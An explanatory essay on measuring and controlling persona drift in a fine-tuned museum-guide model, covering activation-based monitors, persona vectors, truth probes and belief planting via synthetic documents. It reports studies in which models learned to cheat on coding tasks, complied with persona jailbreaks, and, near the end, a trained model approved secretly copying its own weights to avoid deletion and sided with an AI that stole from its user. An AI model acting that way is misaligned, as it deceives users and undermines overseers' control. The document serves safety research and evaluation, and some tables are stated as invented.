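More importantly, the classifier measures style. Maiya and colleagues say their training changes how a model answers more than what it says. In their example, several personas all decline to help a user buy steroids, each in its own voice. An assistant trained to be loving may still care about an email's effects when it writes in a plain business style, and leaving jokes out of a message to a bank may be good judgement.

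Behaviour can also differ between chat and tool use, which matters more than a difference in tone. Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on models that had become misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests with tools.

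If the museum plans to let its captain answer letters and book tours, it should therefore test the corrections there too. It could have visitors ask for a reply in chat, for an email drafted in chat, and for an email that the captain sends with his tools, with the same false claims in all three. These figures are invented:

| Claims corrected | Chat reply | Email drafted in chat | Email sent with tools |
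|---|---|---|---|
| Original guide | 92% | 90% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned captain | 94% | 89% | 68% |

Between the first column and the last, the captain loses 26 points and the original guide loses 7, so fine-tuning accounts for 19 points of the captain's loss. The email format contributes 3 of those points and the tools contribute 16. The museum could keep the captain for conversation and let the original guide handle email. Before it runs the test, it has to decide how to score the captain if he tells a visitor that Vermeer painted *Girl with a Pearl Earring* but then, at her request, sends her class an email crediting Rembrandt.

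## Measuring persona drift from the model's internal activity

So far the museum has judged its captain by what he writes. Once he is on duty, nobody will read and label most of his conversations. Software could instead take a measurement while the model writes. This would cost far less than running a judge model, and it might catch changes that the museum's questions miss. Several research groups have built such measurements from a model's internal activity.

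As a language model processes text, it holds a list of numbers for each token. Each layer computes something from these lists and adds the result to them. The values at a given layer are the model's activations there. In models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each list typically has 3,584 or 4,096 numbers and can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions, just as two numbers give a point on a map. A direction in this space corresponds to a weighted sum of the numbers, with fixed weights. There may be a direction for which this sum is usually larger when the model writes something rude, even though no single number stands for rudeness.

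### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis*, which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues published in January 2026, looks for the direction that separates the default Assistant from other characters. The team worked with three open chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and built an axis for each in five steps:

1. Write 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, with five system prompts for each role. Also write 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. (Claude Sonnet 4 helped with all of this.)
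2. Have the model answer every question under every prompt, which gives 1,200 answers per role. Collect another 1,200 from the default Assistant, with no system prompt or with one that tells the model to answer as itself.
3. Have a judge model label each answer as fully in the role, partly in it or not in it. Discard the answers that are not in the role, and keep only roles with at least ten answers of one of the other kinds.
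4. Average the activations over all the tokens of a role's remaining answers. This average is the role vector.
5. Take the average for the default Assistant and subtract the mean of the role vectors from answers that were fully in the role.

The judge is important because a model told to be a ghost sometimes keeps answering as the Assistant. If those answers stayed in, the two averages would be too close together.

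The existence of an axis proves little, because subtracting one average from another always gives some direction. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, gives better evidence. The team applied it to the role vectors alone, without the Assistant's average. In all three models, the default Assistant lay very close to one end of the main direction, near evaluators and consultants, with bards, ghosts and bohemians at the other end. The cosine similarity between this direction and the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer. (It is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.) So the difference between the Assistant and the other characters seems to be the largest difference among the characters these models play.

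For Qwen, the pirate was among the five roles least similar to the Assistant, so the museum's captain will probably score low on the axis even before he makes a mistake.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a tiny model had only two activations per token, and the team had recorded these averages:

| Character | Average activations | Position on the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Default Assistant | (4, 3) | 4.8 |
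| Consultant | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| Poet | (1, −2) | −1.0 |
| Ghost | (−1, −2) | −2.2 |

The mean of the three roles is (1, −1), so the axis is (4, 3) − (1, −1) = (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by the length gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). The position of any activations h on the axis is their projection, which one gets by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results:

⟨h, v⟩ = 0.6 × h₁ + 0.8 × h₂

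If the captain's answer has average activations of (2, 0), it lies at 1.2 on the axis, between the consultant and the poet. An answer with average activations of (−2, 3) also lies at 1.2, although the two points are far apart. The projection measures only an answer's position along the axis.

Measuring only the Assistant Axis leaves out most of the variation in a real model's activations. Lu and colleagues found that the directions that distinguish characters accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation across ordinary chat answers, depending on the model, and the Assistant Axis is only one of those directions. They think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the answers.

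### Which conversations move a model along the axis

The team then measured drift over whole conversations of up to 15 turns. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the user in 100 conversations per subject with each tested model. The four subjects were coding, writing, personal problems people might take to a therapist, and the nature of AI. The tested models had no system prompt.

Conversations about coding and writing mostly stayed near the Assistant, while those about personal problems and the nature of AI moved well away from it. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users. (Gemma also drifted in some of the writing conversations, possibly because the user had asked for a particular literary voice.)

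The researchers also looked at which messages came before high and low readings:

| Messages that kept the model near the Assistant | Messages that came before a low reading |
|---|---|
| Requests for a bounded task, such as a checklist | Pressure to reflect on its own nature |
| Technical questions | Questions about what its experience is like |
| Requests to edit a text | Requests to write in a specific voice |
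| Practical how-to questions | Disclosures of emotional distress |

The meaning of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the answer had moved since the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position, though they add that the message itself depends on the conversation so far. "Drift" may therefore be slightly misleading, because it suggests a slow slide. Much of the movement could follow the topic, in which case a new topic would bring the model back.

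One of the paper's case studies supports this. A user told Qwen to play a broker who deals in inside information, and the readings dropped. They dropped further when the user asked about the broker's background, and rose when the user asked for explanations of ordinary trading. In half of the repeated runs, Qwen refused to help obtain a fake passport after enough of these explanations, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

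Museum visitors will ask the model, playing a sea captain, about his past. One question from a child about whether he ever lost a man overboard may push the model further from the Assistant persona than ten questions about paintings. The museum's test of long conversations should therefore include false claims made right after questions like that, as well as after talk about train timetables.

### How well the axis predicts harm

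Lu and colleagues tested whether a low reading predicts bad answers. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless opening questions, which gave 2,750 opening exchanges at many points on the axis. They then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful requests and recorded how often the model complied.

The correlation between the reading after the opening and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, with more harm further from the Assistant. The reading accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation, which makes it useful but far from conclusive. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, while models far from it gave them in some roles but not others. For example, the angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon was more harmful.

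In the toy model, the angel might be (2, 0) and the demon (−2, 3). The demon is worse than the angel in a direction that the axis does not measure. A deployer who wants a character other than the Assistant should expect a low reading, and so cannot treat it as an alarm. A reading near the Assistant is more informative, but only about the kind of harm that the experiment tested. The museum worries about a polite guide who agrees that Rembrandt painted everything, and that guide's reading might be very close to the Assistant's.

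### Activation capping

The same team used the axis to limit drift as well as to measure it. Adding a constant push towards the Assistant to every answer made the models more resistant to jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona. A constant push also affects answers that needed no correction, though, so the researchers developed a gentler version called activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

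Here h is the activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis and τ is the lowest allowed projection of h onto v. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the formula moves the activations along the axis until the projection equals τ.

With τ = 3 in the toy model, the default Assistant stays where it is because its projection, 4.8, is already above 3. The captain's answer at (2, 0) has a projection of 1.2, which is 1.8 too low, so the formula adds 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) and moves it to (3.08, 1.44), where the projection is exactly 3. The answer at (−2, 3) also has a projection of 1.2, so it moves by the same amount, to (−0.92, 4.44). Capping changes only the position along the axis, so these two answers remain as far apart as they were.

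The team had to cap several layers at once. It tried different ranges of layers and four values of τ, taken from the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections in its recordings. The 25th percentile worked best, applied to layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. Anyone using the method on another model would need to choose τ again for that model. The paper reports that the average Assistant answer also falls at about the 25th percentile, which is surprisingly low for the character that defines one end of the axis.

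With these settings, the rate of harmful answers to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's plain-language summary of the paper gives a figure of roughly 50%. The models did about as well as before, and sometimes slightly better, on four tests covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence.

The jailbreaks had worked 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so after a 60% reduction, roughly a quarter to a third would still produce harmful answers. The team also chose the settings using results from these same jailbreaks and ability tests, which tends to make the final figures look better. The evidence covers two models and comes from the team that invented the method.

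Lu and colleagues also replayed a few troubling conversations with the same user messages and the cap switched on. Qwen had originally encouraged a user who believed he was awakening a conscious AI, but with the cap it hedged. Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but with the cap it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. This is only a handful of conversations, and because the user messages were fixed, the replays can't show how a real user would have reacted to the better replies.

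The captain may keep his voice under capping. In the inside-information example, the capped Qwen still accepted the role of broker, but steered the user towards legal alternatives or refused. However, none of the four ability tests measured the quality of role-play, and the museum would have to score the character and the corrections separately, as it did for the persona prompt. It would also need to run the model on its own machines, since capping changes the computation inside the network.

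### Persona vectors

The axis measures distance from the Assistant in general. For a single trait, such as flattery, researchers use persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in July 2025. OpenAI found its "toxic persona" feature by searching through millions of candidates, whereas a persona vector starts from a written description of the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues explain the procedure. Two sets of opposite instructions tell the model to show the trait or to avoid it, and the model answers the same questions under both. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the experimenter discards answers that fail either test. The persona vector is then a difference between two averages:

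v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

Their version used 20 questions and five wordings of each instruction to get 100 answers per side, so building a vector takes far less work than building the Assistant Axis. The museum could build a vector for "agrees with visitors' false claims".

Chen and colleagues proposed several uses for the vectors. The simplest is to run the model on a fixed set of prompts before and after fine-tuning and check whether its average activations have moved along the vector. Another is to predict that movement from the training data before any training takes place:

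predicted shift = average of (projection of the training answer − projection of the model's own answer to the same prompt)

Subtracting the original guide's projection accounts for prompts that draw a flattering answer from any model. Suppose a visitor in the training data praises her own theory about a Vermeer. The captain's scripted reply has a projection of 2.4 on the flattery vector, and the original guide's reply has 0.9. The difference is 1.5, so this example would teach the guide to flatter more than it already does. If the guide's reply had also been 2.4, the example would not change how much the guide flatters, however flattering the scripted reply looked.

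The same calculation can rank individual conversations. A curator who has time to read 60 of the 5,000 could read the 60 with the largest differences in addition to a random sample. The ranking would probably help the curator find flattery faster than reading at random, but it only works for traits that have a vector.

### How widely persona vectors work

Chen and colleagues demonstrated the method on a few traits. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried it on 53 traits, including empathy, sarcasm and resourcefulness. They used two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. For each trait, they added the vector to the model's activations at increasing strength and had a judge score the answers.

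The traits fell into three groups. A trait was "natural" if the model already showed it strongly and the vector added little, "steerable" if the model showed it less and the vector clearly increased it, and "intractable" if the method gave no usable result. Adding up the results gives 24 natural traits, 28 steerable and 1 intractable for Qwen, and 29 natural, 18 steerable and 6 intractable for gpt-oss.

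Sycophancy was steerable in both models, which is useful for the museum. The models already showed helpful working habits, such as being resourceful or collaborative, and the vectors for these habits had little effect. A vector for a fault may therefore be more useful than one for the matching virtue.

Safety training can prevent a trait's vector from being extracted. For the trait "evil", the method needs evil answers to average, and gpt-oss refused to write them. Zeng and colleagues instead took a vector from a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral, and added it to the original. At the strongest setting, the average evil score reached about 62 out of 100. The original model already had the direction, so a deployer's failure to extract a vector does not prove that the model lacks the trait.

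Zeng and colleagues did not compare their vectors with random vectors of the same size, so some of the effects may have come from disturbing the model in general. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran this comparison for their four traits, and the results supported a real effect.

### Watching a fine-tuning run

The museum planned to save copies of its model during fine-tuning and test each one. Measuring the model's internal activity could reduce the work this takes. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked seven traits in four open models: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. The researchers extracted a direction for each trait once from each model, before any fine-tuning. Then, every ten steps of training, they ran 115 neutral prompts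 through the model and recorded how far its average activations had moved along each direction.

The team fine-tuned the models on four datasets, measured how often each saved copy gave misaligned answers, and fitted a formula that predicts this rate from the copy's seven numbers. They then tested the formula on three new datasets, counting a copy as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

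Of 468 new copies, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed about four of these (1.8%) and wrongly flagged about five of the safe ones (2.0%). In 20 of the 24 training runs that became dangerous, it gave a warning by the time the answers crossed the 6% line.

The false-alarm rate may look better than it should because more than half of the safe copies came from one new dataset, and the models had barely moved in most of them. The dataset, made of number sequences with sinister associations, was supposed to cause misalignment but didn't, so the 156 copies from its 12 runs counted as safe. Harmless data that changes a model a lot is harder to recognise as safe. In a separate comparison, Nghiem and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning could also cause substantial drift, and that the total amount of drift could not separate good runs from bad ones. Two Llama runs had moved equally far along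 the main direction of drift, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%, and only the pattern across all seven traits distinguished them.

Turning a museum guide into a sea captain is a large but mostly harmless change, so a monitor that measured only how much the model had changed would flag every captain. The museum could reduce this problem by including a few harmlessly trained characters, such as a governess and a pirate, in the runs it uses to fit the formula.

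A formula fitted to one kind of training may not work for another. When Nghiem and colleagues updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, the drift reached its full size within the first ten steps, so its size no longer showed how far the misalignment had progressed. The direction of the drift stayed similar on the harmful datasets they compared.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code and measured its internal movement along a "misalignment" direction. With low-rank LoRA, the model moved towards misalignment and gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time. With full fine-tuning on the same data, it moved slightly the other way and gave them 0.3% of the time. The internal measurement agreed with the behaviour in both cases, which is encouraging. But a museum that tested its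 data with LoRA and then trained all the weights could not assume the trial result would hold for the final model.

### Steering during training

Persona vectors can also change what a model learns. One way to reduce flattery is to subtract the flattery vector from the finished model's activations whenever it answers. Chen and colleagues suggested an alternative, preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. If the added vector already makes the model flattering, the flattering examples in the data are easy to predict, so training should build less flattery into the weights. Inoculation prompting works on the same principle but uses an instruction instead of a vector.

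Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this on two Qwen models and one Llama model. They fine-tuned each on data full of sycophancy or full of invented facts, with the matching vector added at different strengths. Without steering, fine-tuning raised the measured trait to between 89% and 100%. At the greatest strength, these were the levels that remained:

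| Model | Sycophancy | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

Preventative steering reduced both traits, but in most cases a good deal of them remained. Accuracy on MMLU, an academic exam, barely changed, which is the main reason people recommend this method over subtracting the vector later.

The side effects on refusals were sometimes larger than the effect on the trait. For the smaller Qwen model trained on invented facts, steering cut the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 72.3% to 4.4%. Much of that drop may only have undone damage from the fine-tuning data, which had weakened refusals. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama, harmful requests succeeded slightly more often on one benchmark (up from 8.2% to 11.9%) and slightly less often on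 another. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise. A museum that steers its captain away from flattery should still repeat its safety tests as well as its test of corrections.

Whether the misalignment direction is added or subtracted also matters. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted it while training a Qwen model on bad medical advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, and this happened in all three training runs. Pushing the model in random directions by the same amount did not raise the rate. Their explanation is that when the training data is openly harmful, the misalignment direction is only one part of what the model learns, so subtracting it is not a general cure.

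The reasoning behind preventative steering suggests a simpler explanation. A model steered away from a trait during training has to change its weights more to reproduce examples of that trait, and the change remains when the steering stops. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that misalignment fell when Drake and Eberstadt, in the same paper, removed the direction from the activations entirely instead of steering against it. Whichever explanation is right, steering against the direction because it seems safe could double misalignment.

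### Checking the measurement after fine-tuning

Every direction described so far comes from a particular set of weights. Fine-tuning changes those weights, so the flattery vector found beforehand may no longer measure flattery in the fine-tuned model. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether their map of traits survives fine-tuning.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered a finished chat model with vectors from early in pretraining, even though the earliest of these had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. A direction can therefore remain usable through a great deal of further training. Because a low similarity between an old vector and a new one does not prove that the old one has stopped working, the museum has to test what the old vector does.

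It should first extract the flattery vector again from the fine-tuned captain, then add and subtract it to see whether his answers become more and less flattering. It then needs to know whether the reading separates his good answers from his bad ones. The quiz cards are convenient for this because the captain failed on so many of them, correcting 355 false claims out of 500. Suppose the museum picks a threshold on the flattery vector and gets these invented results:

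| | Reading above the threshold | Reading below it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain accepted the false claim | 110 | 35 | 145 |
| Captain corrected it | 90 | 265 | 355 |
| Total | 200 | 300 | 500 |

The alarm catches 76% of the failures, and 55% of its warnings are right. A smaller share would be right in the galleries, because the captain fails on only 6% of claims in plain sentences. Out of 500 such claims, he would accept 30 and correct 470. If the alarm behaved the same way on them, it would catch 23 of the 30 failures but also go off for 119 good answers, so about five in six warnings would be false. That is too many for an alarm that interrupts visitors, but the alarm may be good enough for choosing which conversations a curator reads each week.

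A threshold set on the original guide's answers would be even less reliable. The captain's nautical talk might raise every reading, including those for good answers, so the museum has to set the threshold on the captain's answers. It should reset the threshold after any further training or change to the system prompt.

The best direction for detecting drift may also differ from the best direction for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested truthfulness and sentiment, and found that the direction that best detected a concept differed from the one that best changed it in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Simple differences between averages, such as the Assistant Axis and persona vectors, were closer to the best direction for steering. A museum that only wants to detect drift might do better to train a small classifier on its labelled answers.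 The choice of layer also matters. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which built a similar axis from the Assistant to other personas, found that the effect of steering rose and fell from layer to layer and depended on the layer at which steering began.

All of these methods require access to the model's weights or activations, so a company that uses a closed model over the internet can't apply them. It has to test the model's answers instead, or ask the developer to run the methods. Lu and colleagues tested open models without step-by-step reasoning, and say that none of them was a frontier model.

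## Telling what the model says from what it holds true

Suppose a visitor asks the museum's captain what causes scurvy, and he blames damp sea air, as a captain who died in 1702 might well have done. The flattery alarm does not go off, because he is flattering nobody. But the museum needs to know whether the model can still give the right answer, a lack of vitamin C. If it can, the mistake should disappear when the model stops playing the captain. If the training that produced the captain has changed the model's answer outside the role too, the mistake may also appear in school worksheets the model writes.

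A model playing Charles Darwin may affirm that light travels through the "luminiferous aether", an invisible medium that physicists abandoned long ago. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether such a model's knowledge of physics is intact. They talk about belief, but they measure three fairly modest things: whether the model stands by a claim, whether it reasons from it, and whether its internal activity represents it as true.

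### Claims that Darwin would have accepted

It is hard to test the beliefs of Voldemort, because nobody knows what he thinks about most things. Historical figures are easier. The team chose 15, including Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Victorian spiritualist, and had a language model write 120 statements of each of four kinds for each figure. For Darwin, they look like this:

| | Darwin would have agreed | Darwin would have disagreed |
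|---|---|---|
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |
| False today | The aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |

The main comparison is between the two statements in the bottom row. Both are false, so if the model treats them differently, it is probably because Darwin believed only one of them.

The team created the characters in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B in four ways: a system prompt, up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the conversation, supervised fine-tuning on in-character answers to 300 questions, and Open Character Training, the constitution-based method of Maiya and colleagues. The 300 questions were the same for every character and included "Who are you?" and one about smells that bring back memories, so training on the answers probably taught the models Darwin's voice more than his views on physics.

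For comparison, the team tested models with emergent misalignment, most of them trained on bad medical advice. Darwin's errors were irrelevant to these models, so the team used falsehoods in 13 categories, from Holocaust denial to plain mistakes about capital cities.

### The three tests

A truth probe is a simple classifier that reads from a model's internal activity whether the model represents a statement as true. To build one, researchers run many known truths and falsehoods through the model, record the activations h, and fit a weight for each number in h and a constant b:

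s = w · h + b

A higher score s means that the activations look more like those of true statements. Scores from different models are not directly comparable, so the team put many of its results on a common scale:

position = (s − F) / (T − F)

A claim's position is its score rescaled so that F, the average score of known falsehoods, becomes 0 and T, the average score of known truths, becomes 1. Suppose F is −2 and T is 3. A claim that scores −1 has a position of 0.2. If it scores 0.5 after training, its position is 0.5, so training has moved it by 0.3 of the distance from F to T.

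The challenge test begins after the model has stated a false claim. The user asks "Are you sure?" and adds that many experts disagree. A judge model then decides whether the reply defends the claim, retracts it, hedges or makes no sense, and only an explicit defence counts.

The third test is a follow-up question whose answer depends on whether the claim is true. A captain who believed the damp-air theory would tell a ship's doctor to ventilate the cabins, while one who was only reciting it might recommend lemons.

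### Role-play and misalignment compared

Llama took on the character's identity in every answer when given a system prompt, and in 98% of answers when fine-tuned. But the fine-tuned characters defended their period errors only 14% of the time on Llama and 17% on Qwen. Characters made from prompts or examples defended them even less often. The fine-tuned characters reasoned from these errors in about a third of cases on Llama and a quarter on Qwen.

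The models often backed down while staying in character. For example, when challenged about the aether, the model fine-tuned on Darwin replied, as Darwin, that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty.

The Llama results show how the kinds of training differ. For the two historical characters, the middle column is the movement of period errors minus the movement of falsehoods the character would have rejected. For the misaligned model, it is the movement of Holocaust-denial claims, which moved more than any other category.

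| How the team trained Llama | Movement towards "true" | False claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's answers | −0.03 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | +0.20 | 62% |
| Training that caused emergent misalignment | +0.29 | 56% |

When a prompt or ordinary fine-tuning makes a model play Darwin, its beliefs about physics seem to stay largely intact. Neither method affected belief in modern truths that the characters would have rejected, such as continental drift, significantly more than belief in truths they would have accepted.

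Open Character Training went further. On the probe it came between role-play and misalignment, but in the challenge test, Llama trained this way defended its errors about as stubbornly as the misaligned model did. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original Llama. That is a concern for a museum that wants a deeply convincing captain, because one trained this way may reject discoveries made after his death as well as repeat the errors of his time.

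Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning leads the model to adopt a character it already contains, while training on bad advice partly changes its picture of the world. This is a hypothesis, but their controls rule out some other explanations, including that the misaligned models had more training. Models they trained to play Ada Lovelace, with the same number of examples and the same settings, defended their errors 2% to 10% of the time, compared with 33% to 49% for the misaligned models.

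Fine-tuning may also have rotated the truth direction itself, so that a probe refitted to the new model measured something different. When the team scored the misaligned Llama with the original model's probe instead, the movement for Holocaust denial grew from 0.29 to 0.48. For Open Character Training, the same change cut the movement from 0.20 to 0.04, but keeping the original direction and resetting the two ends of the scale gave 0.39. Every figure is positive, which is some reassurance about the direction of the effect, but its size depends heavily on the choice of probe and scale.

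The controls supported the result less well for characters made from examples. On Llama, the probe's raw score was 0.88 higher for period errors than for other falsehoods when the examples came from the character's own life. The gap was 0.67 when they came from other characters' lives and 0.33 when they were neutral facts about subjects such as Antarctica. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on which person the model was playing.

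The challenge test also has a weakness, which is that a model may defend a claim without holding it true. The misaligned models defended falsehoods in every category at high rates, including ordinary factual mistakes, although the probe readings for those mistakes barely moved on Llama. Sturgeon and colleagues call this a general rigidity. A model trained on confident wrong answers may just have learned to repeat itself. Yet the misaligned Llama defended only 35% of its true statements, so the rigidity did not apply equally to everything it said. A high rate of defence is better evidence of belief when the probe reading has moved as well.

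### What a truth probe may be measuring

The team admits that its probe might track how plausible or coherent a statement sounds rather than whether the model holds it true. The aether is a false but plausible idea, so the two would be hard to separate in that case.

The choice of layer adds to the doubt. The team fitted the probe on bare statements and then used it on chats. In Llama, it still separated truths from falsehoods in chat format at layer 56, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Yet some of the paper's results come from layer 30, including the finding that the fine-tuned characters defended about 7% of claims with low probe scores and 27% of claims with high ones. The correlation between probe score and whether the characters defended a claim is 0.21, so the score accounts for only about 4% of the variation.

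*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tested three kinds of probe on four models and found that irrelevant context also had a sizeable effect on where a sentence fell along the truth direction. Persona prompts seem to have a similar effect. In the Darwin study, a system prompt lowered Llama's readings for every kind of statement, including plain truths. A museum that compared the captain's reading for a statement about vitamin C with the default guide's might wrongly conclude that the captain no longer held the statement true. It should instead compare different statements under the same prompt.

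The most serious counter-evidence comes from Google DeepMind. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues used yes-or-no questions to fit a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B. They included a conversation in which the user declares "opposite day" and asks for wrong answers, so that the direction would follow the facts even when the expected answer was false. They then replayed conversations in which the model claims to be conscious, or talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

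The readings stayed roughly the same for general science questions but inverted for questions about the topic of the conversation, so that the wrong answers now looked factual. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings flipped back and forth with the side the model was playing, even though its weights never changed. A science-fiction story in the conversation had much less effect, perhaps because the model had not been asked to play a character in it.

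Role-play barely moved the truth probe's reading in one study and reversed it in another, perhaps because the setups differed. In the Darwin study, the characters came from a description or from biographical facts, and the probe then read isolated statements. In the chakra conversation, the model had apparently been making the claims in question for several turns. If that is the reason, a model playing a ship's captain may still represent the facts about scurvy accurately when asked about it with no lead-up, but represent the captain's false beliefs as true after ten minutes of explaining the dangers of damp air. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the flips as role-play rather than a deeper change in the model's knowledge. So even a large movement on a truth probe doesn't show that the change will outlast the conversation.

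### Planting a belief with synthetic documents

Some researchers change a model's beliefs on purpose, for example to test whether an auditor can find the change. Their work shows what a lasting change looks like. The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on thousands of documents that all take a false fact for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, describe the recipe:

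1. Write a few paragraphs about a world in which the fact is true, with supporting evidence and consequences.
2. Have a language model invent types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then ideas for each type, then the documents themselves, and revise them.
3. Put a fixed tag in front of every document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. Train the model to predict the text of the documents, as in pretraining.

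The tag and the web pages stop the model from bringing up the planted fact in unrelated conversations. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* describes an attempt to make the model recall the fact more readily by leaving both out.

The team planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 documents for each. Some were events dated after the model's training data ends, so nothing in that data contradicted them. Others were false but conceivable earlier events, or subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane. The rest were egregiously false, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

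They measured "belief depth" in three ways. Generality is whether the model uses the fact it was trained on when nobody mentions it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven and allow for it when estimating a bakery's repair bills. Robustness is whether the model keeps the belief under pressure, including four rounds of debate with another model and being told in its instructions that it has just been trained on something false. The third measure is whether the model's internal activity for the fact resembles its activity for a genuine one.

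The team compared this training with a system prompt, the most persuasive of 20 that a model had written for each fact. Both methods made the model use the fact in related tasks. Under pressure, the prompted beliefs often collapsed, while the trained ones mostly held, except for the egregious facts. Longer reasoning did not reliably help a model to notice the error. One model considered that 350°F was the common advice and settled on 450°F anyway. (The scores leave out ambiguous answers, which, as with the captain's gibberish, can change a rate.)

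A planted belief can also show up in some tasks and not others. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. So we would learn little about the captain from a single question about scurvy.

Ordinary truth probes classified both the prompted and the trained facts as true, except for the most egregious ones. In the Darwin study, by contrast, a prompt changed little, but the two studies used very different prompts. The first tried to convince the model of a particular fact, while the Darwin prompt described a Victorian naturalist and left the model to infer his belief in the aether. If the museum's prompt contains a paragraph explaining that damp air causes scurvy, the study with the persuasive prompt is the better guide.

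Slocum and colleagues then made the probe's task easier by training it to tell planted falsehoods from truths, including true facts planted in the same way. The probe identified most of the falsehoods, but it missed all the events after the end of the training data and three of the five conceivable earlier events. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, since the probe may have picked up some quirk of the synthetic documents, which used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages.

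The museum could accidentally plant a false belief in the model this way if it generated thousands of ship's logs, letters and medical notes to give the captain a richer past, and all of them blamed scurvy on damp air. A few hundred chats about his childhood would carry much less risk, and a curator could find an explicit error in them more easily.

### When a prompt produces the same signs

A removable prompt may be able to produce deep belief. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a tag that stated the fact. They then put a new fact in the tag and checked whether the model acted on it as if it were its own knowledge, without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the original model did so 9% of the time. The rate was 65% after training on 100 facts and 86%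 after training on 10,000.

The model also invented supporting authorities and dismissed the true account as outdated. A method that looks for words such as "false" and "mistaken" in the model's internal activity found no sign that it was treating the new fact as false. Yet the new fact was only in the prompt, and removing the tag would remove it. When a user pushed back, the belief was weaker than one planted by separate training. However, separate training damaged the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, while putting the fact in the prompt mostly preserved it.

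In a further stage, the team rewarded the model for following the fact without naming its source. This raised the scores on some tests, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that it made the scores harder to trust, because the training rewarded almost exactly what the tests measured. A model that was good enough at pretending to believe the fact would pass every test of belief depth that relies on its answers.

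### A planted fact about AI

In 2026, an independent experimenter planted a false fact that, unlike one about cakes, could affect how a model treats people and other AI systems. The experimenter trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 documents from an imaginary 2027 in which a research consortium has found that certain advanced AI agents are moral persons. The model then scored highly on many of the belief-depth tests, but it also did so without the training, when it had only read a description of that world in its prompt.

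One set of 50 questions was about an AI that had stolen from its user and claimed it was owed the money for degrading work. The original model's answers almost never sided with the AI. The trained model's answers sided with it 38% of the time, and the prompted model's did so even more often.

The experimenter then had another model question the trained one in seven scenarios, with five conversations of up to 30 turns in each. In an interview about the welfare of AI systems, the trained model called itself a moral person, although the imaginary finding covered only 11 systems and Qwen was not among them. In one conversation, it approved of secretly copying its own weights to another server to avoid deletion. It received some of its bad marks in this scenario because it kept citing a consortium that does not exist.

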